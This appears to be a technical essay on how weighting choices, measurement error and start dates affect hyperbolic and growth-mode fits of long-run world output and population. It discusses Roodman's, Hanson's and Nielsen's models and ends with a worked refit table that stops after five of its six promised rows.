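Like the direct comparison, the growth-rate regression in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* rules out B = 1 but not an exponential for data up to 1700. The two methods weight the data very differently, so their agreement is more reassuring than a better score on one scale, although both use the same poor data.

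Roodman adds that the simple error in a growth-rate regression may understate the chance of extreme outcomes. The diffusion model is meant to avoid this, and it also removes the choice of scale. Its maximum likelihood estimates would be the same whether Roodman expressed output in levels, logarithms or reciprocals, because the predicted distribution would change along with the data. The fit still depends on an assumption about how the size of the shocks varies with the size of the economy. If ancient shocks were larger than this assumption implies, the model will give too much weight to ancient growth rates.

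## Weighting crowded recent data and uncertain early data

In the output series that Roodman starts in 10,000 BCE, 14 of the 35 growth rates come from after 1500, while only one covers the first 5,000 years. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 raises the total to 97 growth rates, 69 of which come from the last seven decades. How much weight each growth rate should get depends on how noisy it is and on what the researcher thinks makes growth speed up.

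### Weighting by the length of the interval

Suppose growth each year equals the model's prediction plus a random shock with variance σ², and that one year's shock has no bearing on the next. Over Δt years the shocks add up to a total with variance σ²Δt. Average growth is that total divided by Δt, so its variance is

σ²Δt / Δt² = σ²/Δt

Least squares is most precise when it weights each observation in inverse proportion to its variance. Here that means weighting each growth rate in proportion to Δt, the length of the interval it covers, which is interval weighting. A growth rate measured over a century gets ten times the weight of one measured over a decade.

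With these weights, splitting the data into shorter intervals barely changes the fit, because one decade with a weight of 10 affects the curve about as much as ten single years with a weight of 1 each. Interpolated figures therefore distort the fit less than in an unweighted regression. They still make the standard errors too small, because the regression counts them as new evidence.

When Garfinkel added interval weights to the population regressions, B was significantly above zero for most end dates, instead of only those from about 1750 onward, though it was still below 1. But this result depended mainly on one observation, the growth rate for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. When Garfinkel removed it, B was again not significantly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

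It's easy to see why one observation matters so much. In a series that runs from 10,000 BCE to 1700, the first interval is one of 23 growth rates but covers 43% of the years. Its growth rate is also very different from the later ones. These are the averages in Roodman's population series:

| Period | Population growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.070% |
| 1–1700 CE | 0.075% |

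Comparing the last two periods gives a B of about 0.02, or almost exactly exponential growth. The comparison in the section on start and end dates averaged the first two periods together and gave 0.19. So nearly all the acceleration before 1700 in these averages comes from the first 5,000 years, when, as Garfinkel notes, people were first taking up farming.

Dropping the interval makes sense when testing whether growth accelerated among farmers, but not when testing whether larger populations grow faster in general, because the interval is the best pre-industrial evidence that they do. However, a one-off jump at the start of farming could also explain the weighted result.

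The derivation also assumes that shocks are independent from year to year. A comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that a stagnant doubling of the economy is more likely to be followed by another, whichever theory of growth is right. If part of the deviation from the model lasts for a whole interval, averaging over more years doesn't remove it, and the variance becomes τ² + σ²/Δt, where τ is the size of the lasting part.

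Pure interval weighting gives a 5,000-year interval 25 times the weight of a 200-year one. If σ is 1.2% a year, which is roughly what the scatter of 200-year population growth rates between the years 1 and 1600 implies, a τ of just 0.05 percentage points reduces that ratio to about 3.5. Nobody knows τ, so it is sensible to report the fit with and without interval weights, and again without the longest interval.

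### Allowing for errors in the figures

Interval weighting ignores errors in the population figures themselves. Suppose the figures at both ends of an interval have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of a fraction h of the true value. The error in the logarithm of their ratio then has a variance of about 2h², and dividing by Δt to get annual growth gives 2h²/Δt². Adding the shocks gives the full variance:

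σ²/Δt + 2h²/Δt²

The measurement-error and shock terms are equal when Δt = 2h²/σ². Measurement error dominates in shorter intervals and shocks in longer ones. The table gives this interval length for σ = 1.2%, treating each HYDE uncertainty range as one standard deviation, which is only a rough guide.

| HYDE range | Year it applies to | Interval at which the two errors are equal |
|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 2000 | 1.4 years |
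| ±5% | 1900 | 35 years |
| ±25% | 1700 | 870 years |
| ±75% | 1 CE | 7,800 years |
| ±100% | 10,000 BCE | 14,000 years |

On these assumptions, measurement error outweighs shocks in almost every growth rate before 1700, because most of the intervals last between a century and a millennium. Shocks become more important only in modern data.

Correcting for measurement error increases the weight of the oldest interval relative to other pre-modern intervals. By length alone, 10,000 to 5000 BCE counts 50 times as much as 900 to 1000 CE. With measurement error included, it counts about 460 times as much. The population figures for 10,000 and 5000 BCE are less accurate, but the regression spreads their errors over 5,000 years instead of 100. Relative to the 1960s, the oldest interval's weight falls from 500 times as much to about 260. Overall, the correction makes Garfinkel's weighted result depend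 even more on this one observation.

The calculation probably exaggerates measurement error, though. If the errors at neighbouring dates were independent and as large as HYDE's ranges, 200-year growth rates between the years 1 and 1600 would vary by about 0.36 percentage points. In Roodman's series they vary by only 0.08 points. Either neighbouring figures share most of their errors, or the people who made the estimates smoothed them. Shared errors largely cancel when growth rates are calculated. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.9, the measurement term falls by 90%, and so does every break-even length in the table. Smoothing is worse, because it hides real fluctuations without making the figures more accurate.

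### Roodman's discount for old estimates

Roodman accounts for measurement error by multiplying each observation's contribution to the log likelihood by a weight of 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the HYDE range for that date. At h = 1, the value for 10,000 BCE and earlier, the weight is one-third. It rises to 0.47 for the year 1, 0.89 for 1700 and almost exactly 1 today. Roodman adds no separate factor for interval length because the diffusion model already allows for it.

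A footnote gives what Roodman calls a rough theory for the formula. Suppose that the change in output Y between two observations is normally distributed with variance V. The log likelihood then contains the squared change divided by 2V. If both observations also have independent errors with standard deviation hY, the variance of the measured change is V + 2h²Y², which multiplies that term by

1 / (1 + 2h²Y²/V)

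The last step takes Y² as a rough stand-in for V. The two then cancel, leaving 1/(1 + 2h²).

The weak point is the step that sets V equal to Y², which assumes that random shocks between two observations are typically as large as the whole economy. In proportional terms, the variance from shocks is about σ²Δt, which reaches 1 only after about 6,900 years if σ is 1.2%. The discount should be steeper for shorter intervals, because shocks have had less time to build up and measurement error makes up more of the observed change. Keeping σ²Δt in the formula gives the figures in the last column.

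| Interval | HYDE range at its end | Roodman's weight | Weight allowing for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 88% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 900–1000 CE | 46% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 1600–1700 | 25% | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 1960–1970 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If HYDE's errors are independent, Roodman's formula is about right for the oldest interval but discounts the medieval ones far too little. If neighbouring dates share most of their errors, the discounts in the last column are too large. The right discounts for medieval data probably lie between the two columns, which are far apart.

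The weights also treat each observation separately, so they can't account for how an error in one figure distorts the growth rates before and after it in opposite directions. A model that estimates the true series along with the growth law could account for this, but it would be harder to fit.

### Yearly or ten-yearly data after 1950

In principle, a diffusion model needs no correction for crowded recent data, because each yearly observation adds less information to the fit than a ten-yearly one. Roodman writes that if the model is correct, switching to yearly data after 1950 should not give the postwar period too much weight.

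The switch changes the results a lot. The margins below are one standard error, and the last column uses the identity from the first section.

| Start | Data after 1950 | B | Median singularity date | Implied growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 0.518 ± 0.028 | 2060 ± 9 | 4.7% |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 0.630 ± 0.041 | 2041 ± 7 | 7.2% |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.429 ± 0.042 | 2073 ± 14 | 4.3% |
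| 10,000 BCE | Ten-yearly | 0.552 ± 0.049 | 2047 ± 8 | 6.5% |

(One sentence in the paper gives the first pair of exponents as 0.515 and 0.629. The model actually estimates −1/B, and the published values of −1.930 and −1.588 imply 0.518 and 0.630, so the table is right.)

Using yearly data lowers B by 0.11 or 0.12, more than swapping in DeLong's output series or shifting all the early figures does. It also delays the median date by 19 or 26 years, mostly because the fitted growth rate is lower. In the longer series, lowering B while keeping growth at 7.2% would move the date only from 2041 to 2046.

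Fitting the model to yearly data raises the estimated chance that growth starting in 10,000 BCE never takes off from about 1 in 6 billion to 15%, although the standard error is 55 percentage points. The yearly fit has stronger depreciation, which puts the economy's break-even size at $1.16 billion, not far below the $1.6 billion at which the series begins.

Roodman suspects that the yearly data contain short-term swings around a trend. Output fell by 0.7% in 2009, for example, and then grew by 5.8% in 2010. Growth tends to be slower after output has been temporarily above its trend than after it has been below. In the diffusion model, expected growth depends only on the current level of output, so this pattern will look like larger economies growing more slowly. Because yearly data exist only for the modern period, when output is high, the distortion should mainly lower B. Over ten years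 such swings mostly average out, so Roodman mildly prefers the ten-yearly data.

This explanation is plausible, but the data don't support it very well. If output usually returned to its trend, bad years would tend to follow good ones, but in Roodman's series the correlation between one year's growth and the next since 1950 is about +0.3. A return to trend would also make average growth vary less from decade to decade than independent yearly shocks would. Yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so independent shocks would give decade averages a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. The actual figure is 0.72, largely because growth was faster in the 1950s and 1960s. Seven decades is a small sample, but it suggests that deviations tend to last instead of reversing.

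The model's assumption about the size of shocks may matter more. In the diffusion model, the standard deviation of a year's growth shock is σY^(B/2), where σ is now the model's own shock parameter. B therefore controls how quickly both growth and volatility rise with the size of the economy. The preferred ten-yearly fit implies shocks of about 10 percentage points a year in 2019, and the yearly fit implies 4.6. Both are much larger than the 1.4 points in the data.

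Yearly data provide 69 observations of how calm modern growth has been, compared with only seven from ten-yearly data. To match the yearly data, the model needs smaller modern shocks, and lowering B is one way to produce them. Smaller shocks also make slow modern growth harder to attribute to bad luck, so the fitted growth rate moves closer to the 3.7% the world averaged from 2000 to 2019. Roodman chose this link between growth and shocks to keep the equations solvable, and warns that it may make the model's estimate of how random economic history has been inaccurate.

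If this is right, using ten-yearly data hides some of the evidence that the model gets modern volatility wrong, more than it removes a bias. The goodness-of-fit tests also suggest this. Both yearly fits fail the test of whether observations fall evenly across their predicted distributions. The ten-yearly fits pass, but Roodman notes that this may be only because the smaller sample makes failures harder to detect. Anyone citing the 2047 date should therefore mention that yearly data move it to 2073, well outside the 2047 estimate's standard error of eight years.

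### Calendar years or doublings

The formulas so far assume a growth law and deal with how noisy each observation is. Garfinkel and Christiano also seem to disagree about how much history each period contains. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano argues that on a continuous-acceleration view, the five centuries after 1500, the 11,500 years before that, and everything before 10,000 BCE are about equally important. Roodman's output series has about seven doublings in each of the first two periods and five in the third, so this amounts to weighting each doubling equally.

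The alternative is to give every year equal weight, which makes sense if speed-ups come at random dates and not once every so many doublings. The commenter who drew this distinction attributes the calendar approach to Garfinkel's regressions. That's true of the version with interval weights, but the unweighted version counts each published figure equally, which reflects how often historians made estimates. Here is how much of the output series each approach assigns to each period:

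| Period | Share of years | Share of growth rates | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 42% | 3% | 2% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 42% | 20% | 34% |
| 1–1500 | 12% | 37% | 12% |
| 1500–1950 | 4% | 20% | 28% |
| 1950–2019 | 0.6% | 20% | 24% |

The 5,000-year interval behind Garfinkel's weighted result covers 42% of the years but only a third of one doubling. Under a hyperbolic law with B = 0.55, the growth rate should rise by only about 14% over that interval. The lack of acceleration there therefore counts as strong evidence that growth has no steady tendency to speed up if the data are weighted by years, but as almost no evidence if they are weighted by doublings.

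The positions are reversed for the recent slowdown. In Roodman's series, output took 15 years to double, from 1962 to 1977. With B = 0.55, the next two doublings should have taken about 10 and 7 years, but they took 23 and 19. These 42 years hardly matter on the calendar view, because they are about a third of 1% of the record, but on the doublings view they are two of only 15 or so doublings since 10,000 BCE, and both took longer than the hyperbola predicts.

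A defender of continuous acceleration can say that the early millennia contain too few doublings to matter, or that the recent slowdown has been too brief to matter. Using both defences is inconsistent, because the first relies on counting doublings and the second on counting years. Christiano accepts that decades of stagnation should raise the estimated chance of more stagnation, but still expects a significant chance of acceleration in each doubling.

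The choice also affects how graphs look. AI Impacts plots the economy's doubling time against the logarithm of its size, so each doubling takes up the same space. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* similarly graphs growth rates at dates separated by full doublings. The slowdown since the 1970s is easy to see on these axes, but on an ordinary time axis covering 12,000 years it would be narrower than the plotted line.

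Roodman's model comes close to counting doublings, although nobody set its weights that way. The variance of its yearly shocks is proportional to the expected growth rate, g, so average growth over Δt years has a variance of kg/Δt for some constant k. What matters for B is the proportional error in g, and dividing by g² gives its variance:

k / (gΔt)

The quantity gΔt is the total growth over the interval in logarithms, which is 0.69 for each doubling. So the precision with which the model can measure a growth rate, in percentage terms, depends on the number of doublings and not on how long they took. In the preferred fit k is about 0.14, and one doubling determines the growth rate to within about 45%. The 5,000 years after 10,000 BCE determine it to within 78%, and the 69 years after 1950 to within 23%. (These figures are one standard deviation, and they leave out depreciation and the HYDE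 weights.)

A researcher who wants to count doublings in an ordinary regression shouldn't weight each growth rate by how much the economy grew, because that would give extra weight to intervals with lucky shocks and none to periods of stagnation. It is safer to divide the series at dates when output had doubled and compare how long each doubling took, although this leaves only about 15 observations.

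History gives some support to counting doublings. Davidson points out that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. In Roodman's series, these increases took roughly 6,200 and 250 years, a ratio of about 25 to 1. They took about seven and four doublings, which is much closer to a regular pace, though two increases are too few to establish a rule.

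Davidson weights the data differently depending on how far ahead the forecast extends. Recent data are better and more relevant to the next few years, but the long series deserves more weight in longer forecasts. At 3% growth a year, the world economy would double about 3.5 times between 2019 and 2100, nearly as many times as it did between 1950 and 2019. A forecast to 2100 therefore covers about as much proportional growth as the whole postwar record, which is a good reason to use older data as well.

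However researchers weight the data, the slowdown may contain information that Roodman's model can't use. Observations since 1960 have fallen at steadily lower percentiles of the model's predicted distributions, a pattern that independent shocks would rarely produce. But once the parameters are set, the model's forecast depends only on output in 2019, so it would be the same even if growth had been speeding up for the previous 50 years.

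## Locating the boundaries between growth modes

In a growth-mode fit, the date for the start of farming depends mainly on a few early figures, while the date for the start of industry depends more on the choice of equation.

### Hanson's two fits

Hanson measures world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence, and minimises squared errors in its logarithm. The May 2000 version of Hanson's paper gives these results:

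| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Boundary | Doubling time, CES of three | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | start of data | 224,000 years | start of data |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, the form (x^a + y^a)^(1/a) from the first section, with x as the older mode and y as the newer one. Total growth is then a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the newer mode is

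y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The boundary is the date when x = y. Both weights are then one-half, whatever the value of a, so a affects only how quickly the weights shift. The second mode's weight rises from 10% to 90% in ln 81 / (a(g₂ − g₁)) years, where g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates of the first and second modes.

Hanson's fit has a = 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. The farming transition therefore lasts about 2,400 years, or less than three doublings of the new mode. The industrial one lasts about 430 years, or 68 doublings, from roughly 1806 to 2234. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Farming and industry, in his account, helped each other, because better farming technology freed workers for industry and better industrial technology often carried over to farming.

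Hanson gives an average percentage error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES fit. The best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, has an error of 10%. These can't be ordinary average gaps between the curve and the data. In the four-term fit, output grows about 60% between the years 1 and 600. Over the same period, population in DeLong's data grows 18%, and his method gives a slightly lower income in 600 than in 1. The curve must therefore miss the data by 17% or more in at least one of those two years. Hanson also mentions other fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

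The figures make more sense as mean squared errors in logarithms, which would put the typical error at about 13% for the exponentials and about a third for the hyperbola. The exponentials still fit much better, but not to within 2%.

### How far an error moves a boundary

Suppose the two modes are A₁e^(g₁t) and A₂e^(g₂t). Setting them equal gives the boundary:

t* = ln(A₁/A₂) / (g₂ − g₁)

If one level is wrong by a factor f, the boundary moves by ln f / (g₂ − g₁) years, where g₁ and g₂ are the annual exponential growth rates of the older and newer modes. A twofold error moves it by D₁D₂ / (D₁ − D₂) years, where D₁ and D₂ are the corresponding doubling times. When the older mode is much slower, this is close to one doubling time of the newer mode.

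| Boundary | Doubling times | Shift from a twofold error |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, sum | 230,000 and 860 years | 863 years |
| Unnamed mode, sum | 860 and 58 years | 62 years |
| Industry, sum | 58 and 15 years | 20 years |
| Farming, CES | 224,000 and 909 years | 913 years |
| Industry, CES | 909 and 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

The industrial boundary in the sum moves by 20 years instead of 15 because the mode before it was already growing fairly quickly.

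Two population figures are enough to reproduce Hanson's farming date. Hunting supported about 4 million people by 10,000 BCE, and that number was hardly growing. Farming supported about 170 million in the year 1, which is 42.5 times as many, or 5.4 doublings. At 860 years per doubling, the farming term equaled the hunting term in about 4650 BCE, 50 years from Hanson's date.

If hunting had supported 8 million people, the boundary would be about 3790 BCE. Applying the HYDE uncertainty range of ±75% to the year 1 population gives boundaries from 5350 to 2930 BCE. Unless the figures for other dates had the same error, including them in a full refit would make these shifts smaller.

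Errors in growth rates also shift the estimated boundary, especially when it is far from the dates with good data. If the farming mode's growth rate was 10% higher than the fitted rate, counting back from the year 1 gives a boundary about 420 years later than the fitted date.

The formula holds the other parameters fixed, which can make a boundary look far better determined than it is. Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900. In the CES version, industry's doubling time barely changed, from 6.3 to 6.4 years, but its boundary moved from 2020 to 2060. If the growth rates and *a*, the parameter that controls how much output the two terms produce together, were held fixed, a 40-year shift would require an 80-fold error in the level of one term. A refit can instead move the boundary by changing *a*.

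Hanson concluded that timing estimates seem less reliable than growth-rate estimates. The same refits also forecast 20th-century output growth. Output in Hanson's data grew 37-fold, while the sum predicted 35-fold growth and the CES version, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold. The sum's forecast is impressively close, but it depends on only a few 19th-century figures, because the sum's 15-year mode contributed under 3% of output in 1800.

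### What replacing the oldest figures changed

Hanson announced the idea in June 1998 in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which described a current mode that had lasted about a century, with output doubling every 15 years. In March 2000, he counted "at least three" modes in the abstract in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000). A mailing-list reply by the programmer Hal Finney, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Finney 2000), preserves the fitted tables from that draft.

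At that point Hanson was still using Deevey's population estimates for dates before 10,000 BCE. Hanson's April 2000 abstract announced the replacement figures and a clear count of three modes since 2 million BCE. Comparing the March and May tables shows what changed:

| Version | Equation | Modes before farming | Farming | Unnamed | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Sum | 2 | 4760 BCE | 1732 | 1903 |
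| May 2000 | Sum | 1 | 4700 BCE | 1730 | 1903 |
| March 2000 | CES | 2 | 4904 BCE | none | 2019 |
| May 2000 | CES | 1 | 4856 BCE | none | 2020 |

The replacement removed a mode but moved the farming boundary by at most 60 years. The shift is small because the farming date in the formula depends on the population that hunting supported just before farming took over. Both versions use the same population for 10,000 BCE, so they give nearly the same value for it.

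The missing mode is less reassuring, because Hanson had only three population figures before 10,000 BCE to fit two exponentials, which have four parameters. In the March fit, the sum's two early terms doubled every 515,000 and roughly 137,000 years, with a boundary in 615,000 BCE. (Finney's copy gives the second doubling time as 13,000 years, but the number of doublings listed beside it shows this is a misprint.)

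The single hunting mode in May also depends on Hanson's choice to place the estimate of half a million people at 750,000 BCE, the midpoint of its possible range. Here are the average doubling times for three possible dates, using 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE:

| Date given to the half-million estimate | Doubling time before it | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|
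| 1 million BCE | 177,000 years | 330,000 years |
| 750,000 BCE | 221,000 years | 247,000 years |
| 500,000 BCE | 266,000 years | 163,000 years |

Growth is nearly constant only with the middle date. It slows down with the earliest date and speeds up with the latest, as it did in Deevey's figures. So these data can't establish the number of hunting modes.

Hanson's March draft also included a comparison with DeLong's series without the fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods. Finney was alarmed that the main series contained such a subjective adjustment. Removing it lowers annual growth after 1800 by about 0.7 percentage points. If this reduced only the sum's 15-year term, industry would overtake the unnamed mode 26 years later, in about 1929, but the date wouldn't change if both terms fell by the same proportion.

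### Did industry begin in 1730, 1903 or 2020?

Hanson's sum of exponentials gives two candidate dates for the start of industry, because the 58-year mode has no obvious historical counterpart. Hanson thinks this mode is clearly there only to let the equation follow a slow transition. The CES version uses the parameter *a* to fit the slow transition instead, and puts the boundary in 2020.

Finney found a date as late as 2020 puzzling and asked whether farming still produced more than industry in 2000. The fitted terms don't represent the output of separate sectors. With a = 0.094, total output at the boundary is about 1,600 times either term (2^(1/0.094)). Hanson's table implies that total output in 2000 was about 590 times the farming term, even though that term was still larger than the industrial one. The 2020 date marks the midpoint of a change in the growth rate, so a historian would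 have no reason to use it as the start of industrialisation.

Finney also doubted that industry could sustain a 6.3-year doubling time. Hanson (2000) replied on the same list that growth midway through the transition is only half its final rate, so the observed doubling time of about 15 years is consistent with the model. Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, still described the world as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

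Defenders of growth modes have another explanation for the late boundary. Industrialisation began in Britain and the Netherlands, then spread to the rest of Europe, its overseas offshoots, Japan and elsewhere. World output combines the output of countries that have industrialised and countries that haven't, so the global transition would be gradual even if every national one were sudden.

This probably explains only some of the smoothness. By one estimate, British output grew 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, then about 2% a year until the early 20th century, and faster after that. At 0.6% a year, output doubles about every 115 years, which is already far faster than in Hanson's farming mode. Staggered national take-offs can't explain why growth rose gradually within Britain, one of the first countries to industrialise.

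Staggered take-offs also don't explain the growth rate that the CES model approaches. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year. If the gradual transition came only from other countries following the leaders, world growth should end up near the leaders' rate. Some countries have grown very fast while catching up with richer ones, but the leading economies have never sustained anything close to 12%.

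Growth since 2000 also counts against the CES version. Hanson's parameters imply growth of 5.0% in 2000, rising to 5.5% by 2019, but world output grew by an average of 3.7% a year. Adding 0.7 points for new goods, to match the way Hanson's series was built, raises that to only 4.4%. The four-term sum, in which industry starts in 1903, implies about 4.5%. It therefore fits recent growth better and also forecasts better from 1900, although its fourth term is unexplained.

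### Growth modes or continuous acceleration?

DeLong's data can be interpreted without separate growth modes, and AI Impacts treats them as evidence of continuous acceleration. The choice between continuous acceleration and separate modes depends mainly on whether the modes fit well enough to justify their extra parameters.

Each exponential needs a level and a doubling time, so the four-term sum has eight parameters. The CES version also has eight, including a value of the parameter *a* for each transition. A hyperbola has three. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complains that almost nobody in this literature, including Hanson, systematically measures how well the models fit. Kremer is the main exception.

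The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a closer fit and penalises each additional parameter, gives a rough comparison using Hanson's published errors of 1.8% and 10%. If these are mean squared errors, the sum gains about 93 points for its closer fit to 54 observations and loses about 20 for its five extra parameters. The net advantage of about 73 points would look decisive if the errors were independent, but they come in waves lasting centuries. If the data contain only a dozen independent observations, the advantage falls to about 8 points.

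The comparison is also biased against continuous acceleration, because Hanson's hyperbola has no random shocks. Roodman's diffusion model adds such shocks to a hyperbola, and most observations since 10,000 BCE fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. The 19th-century surge is still mildly surprising under this model (p ≈ 0.1), as is the stable growth of recent decades.

Some people who favour continuous acceleration have tried fitting mixtures of exponentials to various populations. They report that the parameters differed greatly between populations and that the fits predicted the following century poorly, and they consider the random hyperbolic model clearly better. These reports are informal, so they deserve less weight than a published comparison. A fair test would make the growth-mode model random too, with probability distributions for how long each mode lasts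 and how much faster the next one is. That needs only about five parameters, close to the number in Roodman's model.

Extra exponentials can also imitate smooth acceleration for a purely mathematical reason. When B = 1, a hyperbola is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the time left before the singularity, and

1/τ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λτ) dλ

Since τ shrinks as time passes, each e^(−λτ) is an exponential growing at rate λ. A hyperbola is therefore a sum of infinitely many growth modes, and a few well-chosen ones can approximate it. Away from the ends of the data, a sum of exponentials, each growing ten times as fast as the one before, can stay within about 11% of a B = 1 hyperbola. With B = 0.5, each rate needs to be about 5.5 times the one before for the same accuracy.

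Hanson's 58-year and 15-year modes differ by a factor of only four, so smooth acceleration could easily produce both. The step from 860 to 58 years is a factor of 15, which is harder to explain that way if B is near 0.5. Hunting and farming differ by a factor of about 270, and exponentials that far apart would approximate either hyperbola poorly. If the early figures are roughly right, the farming transition is therefore better evidence for separate modes than the industrial one, but those figures are also the least reliable.

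### Nielsen's breaks between hyperbolas

Nielsen fits hyperbolic growth to world population in separate periods, with breaks from 500 BCE to 500 CE, from 1200 to 1400, and from 1950 onwards. These breaks depend on the time window and data series at least as much as Hanson's boundaries do.

Nielsen first fits a single hyperbola to the data from 500 CE onwards. It fits well, but some observations after about 1400 lie consistently to one side of it, so Nielsen splits the period in two. The single curve reaches infinity in 2078 and the curve for 1400 to 1950 does so in 2037, so adding a medieval break makes the singularity date 41 years earlier.

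The curves before and after this break don't cross until 2119, so it isn't a boundary in Hanson's sense. In 1300 the earlier curve gives 407 million people and the later one 303 million, so the break is mainly a drop in population. Nielsen links it to five catastrophes between 1260 and 1369, including the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, that together killed about 89 million people. A model with random shocks can treat the drop as bad luck followed by recovery, without adding a new growth mode.

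The ancient break is more like a boundary between growth modes. Nielsen's early curve crosses the single later curve at almost exactly 500 BCE, and population then stays above the later curve for several centuries. The usual estimate for the year 1, 170 million, is about 20% above that curve. Nielsen notes that estimates for that year differ from their average by up to 30%, so choosing a different estimate could remove most of the gap.

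The crossing date also depends on the data before 500 BCE. Fitting the early curve to Kremer's seven figures moves the crossing from 500 BCE to about 130 BCE. Doubling only the 5000 BCE figure moves it back to about 430 BCE.

### Forecasting the next mode

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that it will resemble earlier ones in how long they lasted and how much faster they grew. Two measures of how long a mode lasted are the growth in world product that it added and the number of times its own term doubled while it was the largest term. Hanson also treats the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode, which adds one more observation.

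| Fit and measure | Dates based on human modes | Date based on brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, growth in world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, growth in world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of the largest term | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the dates had already passed when Hanson published them. His conclusion that the next transition is likely within a century therefore depends a lot on the choice of measure and past mode.

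Counting doublings of the largest term shows how boundary errors affect the forecast. Farming lasted about 7.6 doublings, and 7.6 industrial doublings of 6.3 years each after 2020 give the 2067 date. If farming began 909 years earlier, it lasted one more doubling, which delays the next mode by only 6.3 years. But the count starts at the industrial boundary, so moving that boundary by 40 years moves the forecast by about 40 years. With Hanson's parameters from data up to 1900, the dates become roughly 2109 and 2117.

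Forecasts of how fast the next mode will grow depend on how many modes someone counts. In the four-term sum, past speed-ups imply a next doubling time of about 18 days to four years. In the CES version, they imply 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which Hanson calls remarkably precise. Much of that precision comes from the revised early figures. The March CES table had an extra speed-up between its two hunting modes of only about tenfold, and a repeat of that speed-up would give a doubling time of 31 weeks.

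Two completed growth modes provide little evidence about when the current one will end. In the CES fit, world product doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode and 7.6 times during farming, and it has doubled about ten times so far during industry. If a mode has the same unknown chance of ending in each doubling, these figures and a standard uninformative prior give a median wait of another 11 doublings, or about 200 years at recent growth rates. The 90% range is from under one doubling to more than 90, or about 13 to 1,700 years.

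## A worked refit of world population under six choices

A small spreadsheet refit, which is not a published result, illustrates how much start dates and weights can matter. It uses ten population figures, three start dates and two sets of weights, which gives six values of B and six singularity dates.

The figures come from Roodman's table of preferred estimates. In millions, they are 4 (10,000 BCE), 5 (5000 BCE), 168 (year 1), 265 (1000), 438 (1500), 603 (1700), 1,042 (1820), 1,563 (1900), 2,528 (1950) and 5,269 (1990). The table has no entry for 1800, so the refit uses 1820 instead.

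### From ten figures to one exponent

If growth rate = s × P^B, where P is population, then taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(growth rate) = ln s + B × ln P

So B is the slope of a regression of the log growth rate on log population. For now, P is the population at the start of each interval. Here is the calculation for 5000 BCE to the year 1:

growth rate = ln(168 / 5) / 5,000 = 3.5145 / 5,000 = 0.000703, or 0.0703% a year

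The point for the regression is therefore ln 5 = 1.609 across and ln 0.000703 = −7.260 up. The same steps give all nine points:

| Interval | Years | Growth per year | ln P at start | ln growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 5,000 | 0.0045% | 1.386 | −10.017 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 5,000 | 0.0703% | 1.609 | −7.260 |
| 1–1000 | 999 | 0.0456% | 5.124 | −7.693 |
| 1000–1500 | 500 | 0.100% | 5.580 | −6.903 |
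| 1500–1700 | 200 | 0.160% | 6.082 | −6.439 |
| 1700–1820 | 120 | 0.456% | 6.402 | −5.391 |
| 1820–1900 | 80 | 0.507% | 6.949 | −5.285 |
| 1900–1950 | 50 | 0.962% | 7.354 | −4.644 |
| 1950–1990 | 40 | 1.836% | 7.835 | −3.998 |

With equal weights, a spreadsheet's slope function gives B directly. The hand calculation starts by subtracting the column averages (5.369 and −6.403) from the last two columns. Multiplying the two deviations in each row and adding up the products gives 30.04. Dividing that by the sum of the squared deviations in ln P, which is 44.20, gives B = 0.68.

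Calculating the singularity date also requires the fitted growth rate in 1990, when ln P was 8.570. The line gives −6.403 + 0.68 × (8.570 − 5.369) = −4.228, which is growth of 1.46% a year. By the identity from the first section, the singularity comes 1 / (0.68 × 0.0146), or about 101, years after 1990, in 2091.

Interval weighting uses the same steps, but multiplies each product and each square by the interval's length and uses weighted averages. A later start date drops rows from the top of the table.

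### Six exponents and six dates

The last column replaces the fitted growth rate with the actual one, which averaged 1.71% a year between 1980 and 1990.

| Start | Weights | B | Fitted growth in 1990 | Singularity date | Date using actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | Equal | 0.68 | 1.46% | 2091 | 2076 |
| 5000 BCE | Equal | 0.53 | 1.08% | 2167 | 2101 |
| 1 CE | Equal | 1.33 | 5.05% | 2005 | 2034 |
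| 10,000 BCE | Interval | 0.49 | 0.52% | 2386 | 2110 |
| 5000 BCE | Interval | 0.12 | 0.15% | 7550 | 2483 |
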